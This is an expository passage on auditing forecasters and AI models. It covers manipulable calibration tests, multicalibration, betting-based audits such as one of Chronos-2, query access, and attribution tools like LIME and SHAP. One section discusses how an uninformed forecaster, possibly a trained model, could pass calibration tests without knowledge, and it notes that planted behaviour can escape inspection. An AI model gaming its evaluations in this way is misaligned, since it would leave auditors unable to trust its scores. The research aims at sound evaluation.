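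Olszewski and Sandroni prove that a forecaster without knowledge can manipulate any test that passes knowledgeable forecasters and bases rejections only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts already made. This holds even if the test has no deadline, so an auditor cannot fix such a test by collecting more data.

The minimax proof shows that a strategy exists but not how to compute it. Simple procedures can pass calibration tests, but other tests may be harder to manipulate in practice. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) cites work by Fortnow and Vohra on a test that takes a great deal of computation to beat.

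### What calibration leaves out

A forecaster without knowledge can guarantee calibration, but not a good Brier score, which also depends on how well the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. If rainy and dry days alternate, always forecasting a 50% chance of rain is calibrated but scores 0.25, while a forecaster who recognises the pattern can score a perfect 0.

For this reason, *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) recommends judging expertise by the Brier score instead of calibration alone. This is consistent with the minimax proof, which covers only tests that every knowledgeable forecaster passes, because a test with a fixed Brier score cutoff fails some of them. If the auditor rejected every score above 0.15, a forecaster who correctly gave 50% for fair coin tosses would fail with a score of 0.25. The auditor therefore needs to know how predictable the outcomes are, or have another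 forecaster for comparison.

Foster and Hart also show how to improve miscalibrated forecasts as they are made. Their simplest method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. For example, a forecaster who gives 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry day has a Brier score of 0.0625, and the method soon changes these forecasts to 100% and 0%. In the long run, it lowers the score by at least the amount of miscalibration, whatever the weather. The corrected forecasts may still be miscalibrated, but a second, randomised method gives the same improvement and guarantees calibration. Calibration is still useful to someone acting on the forecasts, but it may come from such a procedure rather than from knowledge of the weather.

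A knowledgeable forecaster can also use calibration to mislead. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies how much an expert can gain by steering forecasts while still passing a calibration test. Suppose an analyst knows that half of a set of shares have a 90% chance of rising and the rest have a 30% chance. The analyst earns a commission on every sale, and the client buys any share with a forecast of at least 60%. If the analyst forecasts 60% for every share, the forecasts are calibrated and the client buys twice as many shares as with honest forecasts.

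### Forecasts for histories that did not happen

Most of the tests considered so far use only the forecasts made along the sequence of events that occurred. An auditor could demand the forecaster's whole theory at the start, including the forecasts it would make on Wednesday with and without rain on Tuesday. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, proved that such a test can pass a knowledgeable forecaster with certainty and also resist manipulation. However an ignorant forecaster randomizes its choice of theory, it is certain to fail on infinitely many sequences of events.

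Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. In a 2009 paper, Olszewski and Sandroni constructed an explicit test without that assumption. The auditor first lists infinitely many sequences of outcomes, chosen so that every finite history is the beginning of at least one of them. For each sequence, the auditor calculates a length of time long enough that the theory gives only a tiny probability to the outcomes following the sequence for that long and then departing from it. This calculation uses forecasts for days that haven't happened yet. The test rejects the theory if, however small the auditor sets that probability, the outcomes follow some listed sequence for the required time, without following any one of them forever.

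The test rejects a theory only if the data come close enough to a listed sequence at every strictness level. At level k, a true theory gives this a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ, so its probability of being rejected is zero. But the list is the same for every theory, so some sequences stay close enough to the listed ones to make almost every theory in the ignorant forecaster's lottery fail.

The drawback is that the test may rarely reject an ignorant forecaster. The sequences on which such a forecaster fails form a large set in a topological sense, but they may still be unlikely. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant forecaster will probably fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. They describe versions of the test that can reject a theory after finitely many days, but no test of this kind can also guarantee a verdict by a fixed date. If it did, the minimax proof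 would apply again, even if the tester had the whole theory.

No test can pass every true theory and reject every false one. Dekel and Feinberg consider a theory that gives an event a 50% chance every day. A test that passes this theory when it is true must pass it on some sequences of outcomes. If one of those sequences was predetermined, the theory is false but still passes.

### Comparing forecasters

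An auditor can compare two forecasters to find which is better informed without determining whether either is right. For each forecaster, the standard comparison multiplies the probabilities it gave to the outcomes that occurred. If the products are f and g, the first forecaster's share of the credit is f/(f + g).

*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives an example in which a fair coin decides whether it rains each day, while one forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain and the other always gives 10%. If it rains on five of the first ten days, the product of the probabilities that the first forecaster gave to the actual outcomes is about 135 times the second's, so the first gets over 99% of the credit. Both forecasters are wrong, but the first is closer to the true probability of 50%.

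An ignorant forecaster can't manipulate this comparison against a rival who knows the true probabilities. Whatever strategy it uses, the chance that its product ever reaches 20 times the rival's is at most 1 in 20. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains the ratio of the products as the winnings of a gambler who bets at the rival's odds. Because those odds are the true ones, the gambler can't expect to profit.

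The time needed to identify the better forecaster depends on how much the two disagree. If the true chance of rain is 60% every day and the ignorant forecaster gives 50%, it takes about 150 days on average for the likelihood ratio to reach 20 to 1 in favor of the informed one. If the ignorant forecaster gives 55%, it takes about 590 days. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) reports a result by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that if one forecaster knows the true process, either the comparison identifies that forecaster or the other's predictions were close to its own.

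A cross-calibration test compares forecasters by checking their calibration separately for each combination of forecasts they give. In the earlier example, one forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain every day, and the other gave 60% on half the days and 0% on the rest. Both were calibrated, but on days when the second gave 60%, it rained 60% of the time, so the first fails the cross-calibration test. Two forecasters can both pass in the long run only if they agree on nearly all days.

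Agreement between two forecasters doesn't prove that either has independent knowledge. An entrant in ForecastBench that copies the market price will agree with a well-informed market, and AI weather models that share the same error will agree with each other. Comparing forecasters also can't always show which one is right. If two forecasters disagree for the first hundred days and agree forever after, the later data can't settle the question.

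The auditor also needs to see the outcome of every forecast. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies cases where a decision-maker and an adviser recommend different actions and the auditor sees only the result of the action taken. A scoring test can identify the better informed of the two if they choose at the same time, but in general no scoring test can do so if one sees the other's choice first. Using a test that identifies the better informed party can also lead to worse decisions. With two options, no such scoring test can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and choosing at random achieves half.

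### Contracts that an ignorant forecaster would refuse

An auditor could also penalize forecasters who fail the test. Suppose a contract pays 10 for a theory and charges 100 if the test rejects it. A forecaster who knows the truth and has a 5% risk of rejection expects to gain 5. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant forecaster can expect almost as much and will sign too. If the test isn't manipulable, the ignorant forecaster could lose 90 on some sequences of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni show that this deters an ignorant forecaster who judges the contract by its worst case. A more optimistic one might still sign.

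Such a contract needs one of the tests that aren't guaranteed to reach a verdict by a fixed date. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, consider contracts that depend on a single outcome from a finite list. If experts can't learn anything more before they report, every charlatan would also accept any contract that every expert would accept, again by the minimax theorem. The result changes if experts can learn more before they report.

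In their example, one model gives an uncertain event a 75% chance and another gives it 25%. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right model 75% of the time. Under the contract, the forecaster receives a fixed payment, names the less likely outcome, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. Suppose the payment is 39, the penalty is 80 and the study costs 5. A charlatan who thinks both models equally likely pays the penalty half the time and expects to lose 1. An expert who starts with the same belief can run the study, which lowers the chance of a penalty to 37.5% and makes the expected gain 4.

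With these payments, a charlatan who gives either outcome less than a 48.75% chance will still sign. The contract deters only charlatans who think the two outcomes are almost equally likely, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter every charlatan and still attract experts. The auditor must also know roughly how useful and expensive the expert's research would be.

### Limiting what the world can do

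The minimax proof applies only if the test accommodates a wide range of distributions. An auditor who can rule some out may be able to design a test that is harder to pass without knowledge. Suppose the auditor knows that the chance of rain is the same every day and that the days are independent. The forecaster must name that chance in advance, and passes if the frequency of rain over 1,000 days is within 5 percentage points of it. A knowledgeable forecaster almost always passes, while one who picks a number blindly has about a one in ten chance.

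This works because the set of allowed processes is not convex. If a coin toss sets the chance of rain at either 20% or 80% for all later days, the days in the resulting mixture are no longer independent, because the weather on the first few days reveals how the coin landed. The test doesn't have to pass a forecaster who announces such a mixture, so the minimax proof fails.

Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, allow these mixtures but require the process to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. For tests that use only the forecasts actually made, the possibilities are:

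| What the auditor assumes | Limited data | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the process | Every test is manipulable | Every test is manipulable |
| The process is exchangeable | Every test is manipulable | A non-manipulable test exists |

*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes another test, for processes whose long-run frequencies a forecaster can learn from data. The forecaster names a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies, and the auditor tests that prediction. A knowledgeable forecaster passes this test, which an ignorant one can't manipulate.

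The auditor's assumption has to be correct, and assuming that the process is exchangeable rules out distribution shift. If someone builds a weir or a hospital changes its treatment, the order of the outcomes matters. Strong assumptions can also make the forecaster unnecessary. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) point out that an auditor who knew that the days were independent and had equal chances of rain could estimate that chance from the data without the forecaster.

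### Do the theorems apply to trained models?

The theorems hold whether or not anyone intends to deceive, though they describe a human expert who does. They show that a strategy for passing exists, and a developer could arrive at part of one by adjusting a model until it passes. Developers ordinarily correct a model's probabilities until they are calibrated, which is useful but makes calibration weaker evidence that the model has any information about the outcomes. Training on the Brier score is different because no strategy can guarantee a low score without that information.

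The manipulating strategies also need feedback. A forecaster that never sees outcomes can't be calibrated both in a place where it rains every day and in a place where it never rains. A model with fixed weights and no access to earlier results therefore can't carry out Foster and Vohra's procedure, but a system that searches the web or stores its scores could in principle. This literature contains no evidence that trained models do this. The simpler danger is that real outcomes aren't chosen to defeat the forecaster, so in a stable climate a model can pass a calibration test by always forecasting the average.

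A saved copy of a trained model can produce any forecast in the model's full theory on request, which a human expert can rarely do. For 30 days of rain or no rain, a full theory contains more than a billion forecasts, one for each possible history before each day, which is too many for a person to write down. An auditor with a saved copy can get the forecasts needed for the tests that Dekel and Feinberg proposed. The copy has to stay fixed, including any random numbers it uses, or its answers may not belong to the theory behind the original forecasts.

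Even so, the auditor can't get a verdict from one of those tests by the end of the year, since a deadline makes manipulation possible again. Real inputs are also much richer than a list of rainy and dry days. For a language model that reads the news, the auditor would have to invent the articles that people would have written if events had gone differently, and the model's answers would depend on how well the auditor did this.

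Keeping the test secret is more practical, because the forecaster in the minimax proof knows how the auditor will test it. Olszewski and Sandroni show that the forecaster can also manipulate a randomly drawn test if it knows the odds of each test being drawn. But no single strategy can manipulate every test at once, so an auditor can record a model's forecasts first and tell the developer about the test afterwards. The auditor should still write the test down in advance, because trying enough tests will probably turn up one that even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities fails by chance.

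## What an auditor gains from more information and access

A forecaster can be calibrated overall and for broad groups, yet wrong for every smaller group within them. Suppose a clinic treats equal numbers of young men, old men, young women and old women, and a model gives every patient a 50% chance of recovery. 70% of the young men and old women recover, but only 30% of the old men and young women. Half of all patients recover, as do half of the men, the women, the young and the old, so the model is calibrated overall and for each of these four groups. Only an auditor who looks at age and sex together will find that every forecast is 20 percentage points away from the recovery rate for patients of that age and sex.

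The auditor in this example needs more information about the patients to find the error. Other errors only show up if the auditor has more access to the model.

### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration, which researchers on algorithmic fairness introduced in 2018, requires a forecaster to be calibrated within every group on a list. The groups can overlap. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define it with a tolerance α. For every group S on the list and every probability v that the model gives to members of S,

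| (share of those members for whom the event happens) − v | ≤ α

The definition exempts forecasts that the model gives to very few members of a group, because nobody could check them with a reasonable amount of data. The exempt cases can make up at most a share α of any group.

Multi-accuracy is weaker than multicalibration because it requires only that the average forecast in each group match the average outcome. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of recovery, and a model forecasts 100% for a random half of each group and 0% for the rest. Its average forecast is right in every group, although every individual forecast is wrong. The model fails multicalibration because only half of the patients with a forecast of 100% recover.

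A developer can make a model multicalibrated by correcting it one group at a time. If a group of patients with the same forecast makes up a share w of all cases, and the forecast is off by g, correcting it lowers the Brier score by w × g². In the clinic, each of the four corrections lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, so together they bring it from 0.25 to 0.21. The score can't fall below zero, so a developer who makes only corrections that lower it by at least 0.001 will finish after at most 250 of them. The developer doesn't need to know which features the model uses, and the corrected model is as opaque as before.

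The main practical limit is data. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are more than a million possible combinations, and most of them will contain few patients or none. The auditor also has to think of the right groups and have records of who belongs to them. (A forecaster that sees past outcomes and knows the list of groups can still pass without knowledge, as with other manipulable tests.)

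### Betting against a forecaster

An ordinary significance test assumes a fixed amount of data. If an auditor monitors a model in use by repeating the test every day and stopping at the first significant result, the test will raise a false alarm far more than 5% of the time. Testing by betting avoids this problem. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) applies it to quantile forecasts, which many businesses use to decide how much to stock. A 70% quantile forecast of daily sales should be met on 70% of days, meaning that sales are at or below the forecast.

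The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each forecast before seeing the outcome. Wealth then changes according to

M_t = M_(t−1) (1 + λ_t Z_t)

where M_t is the auditor's wealth after day t, λ_t is the bet, and Z_t is 0.3 if the forecast is met and −0.7 if it isn't. A positive bet wins money when the forecast is met and a negative bet wins when it isn't. The auditor must keep λ_t between about −3.3 and 1.4, so that wealth can never become negative.

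If the forecasts are calibrated, the expected multiplier is 0.7 × (1 + 0.3λ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7λ) = 1, whatever the bet. The auditor then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the stake, so rejecting the forecaster at that point carries at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, however often the auditor checks the results and whenever they stop. This holds even if sales on different days are related or conditions change over time.

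Suppose a shop runs promotions on half of all days, in no predictable order. Demand stays within the 70% forecast on 50% of promotion days and 90% of other days. The forecasts are too low for promotions, so if the shop stocks exactly the forecast amount, it will run short on half of those days instead of 30%, and it will stock too much on other days. An auditor who knows about the promotions can bet −1 on promotion days and +1 on the rest.

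| Day | Forecast met | Bet | Multiplier if met | Multiplier if not met | Average growth of log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 50% | −1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.087 |
| Other | 90% | +1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.116 |

Log wealth grows by about 0.10 a day on average, so the auditor should reach the threshold of log 20, or about 3.0, in about 30 days. Luck matters a lot over such a short period, and roughly one audit in ten would take more than 60 days. Betting differently wouldn't speed this up much. If p is the true share of forecasts met, log wealth grows fastest with a bet of (p − 0.7)/0.21, which is −0.95 on promotion days and +0.95 on others.

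An auditor who doesn't know which days have promotions sees only that the forecasts are met 70% of the time, as they should be. Betting +1 every day would shrink log wealth by about 0.18 a day, and no other strategy can make it grow on average. More data doesn't help. Antonov and colleagues prove that if a forecaster is calibrated relative to what the auditor knows, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting it, even if a better-informed auditor would reject it within weeks. Their example is a wholesaler who checks a retailer's forecasts against total sales without seeing the promotion calendar.

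Past results can sometimes make up for a missing feature. If promotions came in long runs, a missed forecast today would suggest a promotion tomorrow. Antonov and colleagues simulated a similar situation, in which the chance of meeting each forecast depended on whether the previous one was met. An auditor who used the previous result usually rejected the forecasts quickly, while one who ignored it mostly failed to reject them in 1,460 rounds, or rejected them only near the end.

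### The Chronos-2 audit

In practice an auditor doesn't know which days the forecaster will get wrong, or in which direction. The auditing programs that Antonov and colleagues wrote start with a bet of zero. Each bet is a weighted sum of features such as promotions, prices and the day of the week, and the program adjusts the weights after every outcome. The 5% limit holds while the program learns, because each bet uses only earlier results and information available before the outcome. Learning delays detection, but the weights show which features exposed the error.

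The researchers first tested the method on 1,000 simulated series with correct forecasts, and its false alarm rate was close to 5%. They then audited Chronos-2, an Amazon forecasting model with 120 million weights, on sales from 1,115 stores of the drugstore chain Rossmann. For each day a store was open, the model received sales and other data from the previous 365 open days and forecast the next day's sales. Half of the stores had at least 391 days of forecasts.

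An auditor who checked only how often the forecasts were met rarely rejected the model at the middle quantiles. Auditors who also knew which days had promotions or were Saturdays rejected it at far more stores. On simulated sales data, the most revealing features were promotions and price. Auditors rejected Moirai-2, a smaller model from Salesforce, more often.

Chronos-2 received every sales-related feature that the auditors bet on, including the promotion calendar for the day it was forecasting, so missing information doesn't explain its errors. It didn't use the promotion data well enough. The audit doesn't show what the model relied on instead. It also doesn't measure how much the errors would cost a store, and even a small error will eventually lead to rejection if it lasts. The researchers used the model as released, and training it further on Rossmann data might have reduced the errors.

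Watching more features doesn't always make detection faster, because the program has to learn more weights. An auditor could run a separate bet for each feature, but reporting only the most successful one would bring back the problem of choosing the best of many attempts. The auditor can instead average the wealth of all the bets and reject when the average reaches 20. For Rossmann the researchers averaged 18 bets, so a single bet would have to reach 360 to cause a rejection on its own.

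### Four levels of access

So far the auditor has used only past forecasts and outcomes. Dwork and colleagues study what changes when the auditor can also query the model or read its code. In their example, a medical board audits a model that forecasts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patient files with either all real outcomes or all simulated ones, which a computer draws at random using the model's forecast for each patient as the probability of survival. If the board can't tell which kind it has, it has no evidence against the model.

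A test in this framework is a program A that reads a file and answers 1 or 0. The model is outcome indistinguishable for a set of tests if, for every A in the set,

| Pr[A answers 1 on a file with a real outcome] − Pr[A answers 1 on a file with a simulated outcome] | ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Unlike the tests in the previous section, A has no pass mark. It could ask whether two hospitals have the same survival rate, for example, and the model would only have to produce the same answer as reality, whatever that is.

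| Level | What the auditor sees besides each case and its outcome | What the model has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Nothing | Multi-accuracy |
| Past predictions | The model's forecast for that case | Multicalibration |
| Queries | Its forecasts for any cases the auditor chooses | More than multicalibration |
| Code | The whole program | At least as much as with queries |

We can see the link to multicalibration from a test that outputs 1 if a patient belongs to a certain group, has a 70% forecast of survival and survives. Suppose 5% of all patients are in the group and have that forecast, but only half of them survive. The test then outputs 1 in 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of cases with real outcomes, and in 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5% with simulated outcomes. The gap is the share of these patients times their calibration error, so a model that passes every test of this kind is close to calibrated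 in every group that isn't tiny. Dwork and colleagues also prove the converse, that every set of tests that use past predictions has a corresponding list of groups, and a model that is multicalibrated on those groups passes the tests.

A model can pass an auditor's tests even when its forecasts are far from the truth. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible calculation on their files can tell the two groups apart. A model that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival is wrong about all of them, yet it passes every feasible test, even if the auditor has its code. No one could make a better forecast from those files. If someone later develops a blood test that separates the two groups, the same forecasts will fail immediately, whereas more access to the model would not have made them fail.

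### Why queries can reveal more than past predictions

Dwork and colleagues show that, for any set of tests that use only past predictions, some model can pass them all without being much more complex than the tests themselves, however complicated the world is. If the auditor's tests have size s, a model of size proportional to s/ε² is enough. This guarantee no longer holds when the tests can query the model.

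The hardness proof constructs a world in which outcomes depend on a counting problem. The problem is to count the groups of k people in a network who all know one another. This is easy for k = 3, but every known method takes much longer as k grows. The outcome in each case is a yes-or-no fact derived from the count for some network and some k.

An auditor with query access can check a hard answer by asking easier questions:

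1. The auditor counts groups of three directly and checks that the model gets them right.
2. To check the model's answer for groups of four, the auditor takes each person in turn and asks the model how many groups of three there are among that person's acquaintances. Every group of three who know each other and also know that person forms a group of four. Adding up the answers counts each group of four once for each member, so the auditor divides by four.
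3. The auditor then uses the model's answers for groups of four to check groups of five, and continues up to k.

For a network of 100 people, each check takes about 100 questions, plus some extra to correct for occasional wrong answers. A model that passes all the checks must have solved the hard problem, which the auditor never has to do. If the problem is as hard as most researchers believe, no fast model can solve it. An auditor who had only past predictions would be very unlikely to find answers among them for the particular smaller networks that the check requires.

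Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least have query access to the models they audit, and mention the risk scores that many US courts use. Their proof gives this demand limited support, because it depends on an unproven assumption about how hard the counting problem is and shows a benefit from queries only in a setting constructed for the proof. Nobody has shown that patients or defendants resemble that setting. The proof also compares queries only with past predictions, so it doesn't establish how much an auditor would gain from seeing the code.

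The advantage also disappears if the auditor has to ask all the questions in advance. Suppose an auditor queries the model, writes a summary of limited length and then loses access. For every possible summary, we could write a test that already contains it and uses only past predictions. The one with the right summary would work just as well. So a regulator who runs a fixed set of cases through a model before approving it doesn't get the benefit shown in the proof, which comes from choosing questions in response to the case at hand.

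A simpler argument for query access, which needs no complexity theory, is that past predictions cover only the inputs that occurred. An auditor often wants to know about other inputs, such as the same patient with a different blood test time or the same question without the market price. With the two river gauges, one query could settle a question that ten years of past forecasts left open. Many methods for scoring how much each input contributed to a forecast need queries for this reason.

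An auditor with access to the code can run queries and study the calculations directly, but inspection can't always rule out behaviour that someone has planted in the model.

### Testing for outside information

An auditor may also want to know whether a forecaster uses information beyond a known set of variables. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this to find out whether doctors use helpful information that an algorithm doesn't receive, for instance from talking to patients. Let X be the known variables, Y the outcome and Ŷ the forecast. If the forecaster has no useful outside information, Ŷ and Y are independent given X, so among cases with the same X, those with higher forecasts don't turn out differently from those with lower forecasts.

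To test this, the auditor finds pairs of cases with the same X and measures the forecaster's total error on them. The auditor then swaps the two forecasts in each pair with probability one half, measures the error again, and repeats this many times. If the forecaster has no information beyond X, the swaps should reduce the error about as often as they increase it. If almost every set of swaps increases the error, the forecaster must have had other information that distinguished the cases.

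Suppose an auditor finds ten pairs of patients with identical records. In each pair, one patient needed treatment and the other didn't, and the forecaster gave one a 60% chance of needing it and the other a 40% chance. If the patient who needed treatment got the higher forecast in nine of the ten pairs, randomly swapping the forecasts within each pair would do at least as well only about 1% of the time (11 in 1,024).

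Comparing accuracy alone can't show whether one forecaster uses information that another lacks. Alur and colleagues tested for such information in doctors' decisions about emergency patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors at identifying who needed to stay in hospital. Yet the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained useful information that the score lacked. The doctors used their knowledge less consistently, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy might replace them with the score and lose that information.

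Alur and colleagues designed the test for people, but it could also help with opaque models. If X is the market price, the test would show whether an entrant in ForecastBench adds anything to the price it was given. If X contains everything the developer claims to have given the model in a backtest, a rejection would suggest that information from after the forecast date had leaked into the model.

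Few cases match exactly, so Alur and colleagues also allow pairs that are close. This can cause false alarms, because a difference in forecasts may come from the small remaining difference in X. Their upper limit on the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of pairs. If the chance of the observed arrangement in the worst-matched pair differs from one half by 0.001, the limit with 50 pairs rises from 5% to about 10%. If it differs by 0.01, the limit is about 45%, which is too high to be useful.

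Close matches are riskier with a model than with a person. People's judgements vary somewhat even between identical cases, which obscures the effect of small differences in X. A model that always gives the same output for the same input doesn't vary in this way, so an auditor should insist on exact matches. If such a model gives different forecasts for two cases with exactly the same X, it must be using information outside X, and the auditor needs the test only to find out whether that information helps to predict the outcome. The test won't detect outside information that doesn't help, so a model could pass while relying on a patient's race if race didn't make its forecasts more accurate.

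### Comparing models with few measurements

All of these tests need outcomes, which can be expensive to establish. To check a model's forecast of how two proteins interact, researchers may have to make and purify the proteins and then image them with an electron microscope. With the usual approach, comparing two models' accuracy to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 such measurements.

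In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) reduce the measuring an auditor must do to a single value by using two competing helpers, at least one of whom is honest. The helpers might be the two companies selling the models. The auditor sends both helpers the same random sample of cases, and each reports the models' forecasts and the true outcomes. If the reports agree, they must be correct, because one of the helpers is honest. If they disagree, the auditor checks one disputed value and from then on trusts the helper who was right about it.

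If two almost equally good models agree on 999 of every 1,000 cases, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about one case that could separate them. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the helpers supply random cases on which the models disagree, with checks that prevent a dishonest helper from choosing favourable ones. To choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, the auditor needs a number of these cases proportional to 1 + 1/ε². The auditor still makes only one measurement, whereas with a single helper who might be lying, it would have to measure almost every possible case to get a similar guarantee. For other measures of error, the guarantee weakens to 3 + ε times the error of the better model.

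Most of the work moves to the helpers, who have to make the other measurements or already know the results. Searching for disagreements can also take them a very long time. Canetti and colleagues show that, in general, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the input, even if everyone can read the models' code. The paper also describes one setting in which helpers who already know something about the models can work faster.

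Forecasts of public events don't need this approach, since everyone can see whether it rained or who won the election. It is more promising where experts have to decide what happened, as with sepsis. A hospital could ask two vendors to report the correct diagnosis for a sample of past patients and have its own doctors review one disputed record. But the vendors may disagree because they define sepsis differently, as Epic and the University of Michigan researchers did, so the disputed record would only show whose definition the hospital's doctors share. The method also assumes that an honest vendor makes no mistakes. If an honest vendor has mislabelled one patient and the hospital checks that record, the hospital will trust the other vendor's diagnoses for all the remaining patients.

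## Explaining a forecast by scoring its inputs

The Chronos-2 audit found that the model used promotion data too little, but it could not show what the model relied on instead. To find out what a model relies on, developers and auditors often use attribution tools, which score each input by how much it contributed to one forecast. The tools can give different scores for the same forecast because they measure different kinds of contribution.

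### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output of a model by fitting a simple formula around it. For a text, the procedure is:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text and delete random words from each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the words that remain, using only a handful of words.

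The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the copies z, f(z) is the model's output, g(z) is the formula's output and π(z) is the copy's weight. The coefficients of g are the explanation. An auditor needs only query access to compute them.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts. Using only newsgroup data, LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

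The explanation depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of a flood at any river level up to 3 metres, and adds 40 percentage points for each metre above that. Today the river stands at 2.8 metres. If LIME samples levels within 10 centimetres of today's, the best line is flat, which implies that the level has no effect. If it samples levels spread evenly over 2 metres on either side and weights them equally, the best line rises by about 17 points per metre. Both lines are correct fits, but someone worried about heavy rain tonight needs the one fitted to the wider range. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook several sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME.

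### Shapley values

LIME describes how the forecast changes near the actual input. Shapley values instead divide the gap between this forecast and the average one among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to share a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 on an average day. Knowing only that today has a promotion raises the expected forecast to 140, knowing only that it is Saturday raises it to 110, and knowing both raises it to 170. If we reveal the promotion first, it adds 40 and Saturday adds 30. If we reveal Saturday first, it adds 10 and the promotion adds 60. Averaging over the two orders gives the promotion 50 of credit and Saturday 20, which add up to the difference of 70 between 100 and 170.

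For n inputs, the credit of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the expected forecast when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned this into a widely used method called SHAP. The paper showed that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the credits add up to the forecast, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when a change to the model makes the input contribute more. Twenty inputs give more than a million sets to try, so the software usually estimates the credits from a sample. One of its methods is LIME's linear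 fit with a particular choice of weights.

For a linear formula with independent inputs, each input's credit simplifies to its coefficient times its difference from its average. In Altman's Z-score, the coefficient on earnings as a share of assets is 3.3. If a company earns 2% of its assets and the average company earns 12%, the credit for its earnings is 3.3 × (0.02 − 0.12) = −0.33.

### Credit for an input the model never reads

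The formula needs a value for v(S), but most models can't run with inputs missing. The tool has to fill in the missing values, and how it does so can completely change the scores.

Suppose a model reads only the upstream gauge of the two river gauges that always agreed, and outputs that gauge's reading, x₁. Both readings are in metres above normal, so their average is 0, and both gauges read 1 today. A tool that varies the inputs independently fills in a missing reading with values from other days, whatever the other gauge shows. A tool that keeps the usual correlation uses only values from days when the other gauge read the same as it does today.

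| Known readings | Expected output, inputs varied independently | Expected output, usual correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Upstream only | 1 | 1 |
| Downstream only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Upstream credit** | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ |
| **Downstream credit** | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ |

In the last column, the downstream gauge gets half the credit although the model never uses it. This is defensible if the scores are meant to show what can be inferred about the forecast from each reading. Someone who learns only that the downstream gauge reads 1 can infer that the upstream gauge does too, and work out the forecast. The other column shows how the forecast would change if one reading changed by itself, for instance because a gauge broke.

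Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for varying the inputs independently, because dropping an input is an intervention on the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland argued against this for risk management. They objected that independent variation runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as one gauge reading 1 and the other 0. The model's output may be arbitrary for such inputs, because its training never included them. A weather model has this problem across its whole map, because neighbouring points have almost the same pressure and changing one point alone creates an atmosphere that could not exist.

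Keeping the correlation avoids impossible inputs, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that it requires another model of how the inputs are related. The paper also describes a dispute over whether an input the model doesn't use should ever get credit. Some researchers find such credit paradoxical, while others welcome it because it can reveal indirect influence, as when a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode and the postcode reflects race.

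*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice should depend on the application, so an auditor has to know which one the developer made. Suppose the upstream reading were a forbidden input. With the correlation kept, its credit would be ½ although it determines the whole forecast, and if nine other inputs always matched it, its credit would be only a tenth. The auditor also couldn't use these credits to tell apart models that put a weight of w on one gauge and 1 − w on the other, because the credits are ½ and ½ for every w. Varying the inputs independently would give credits of w and 1 − w.

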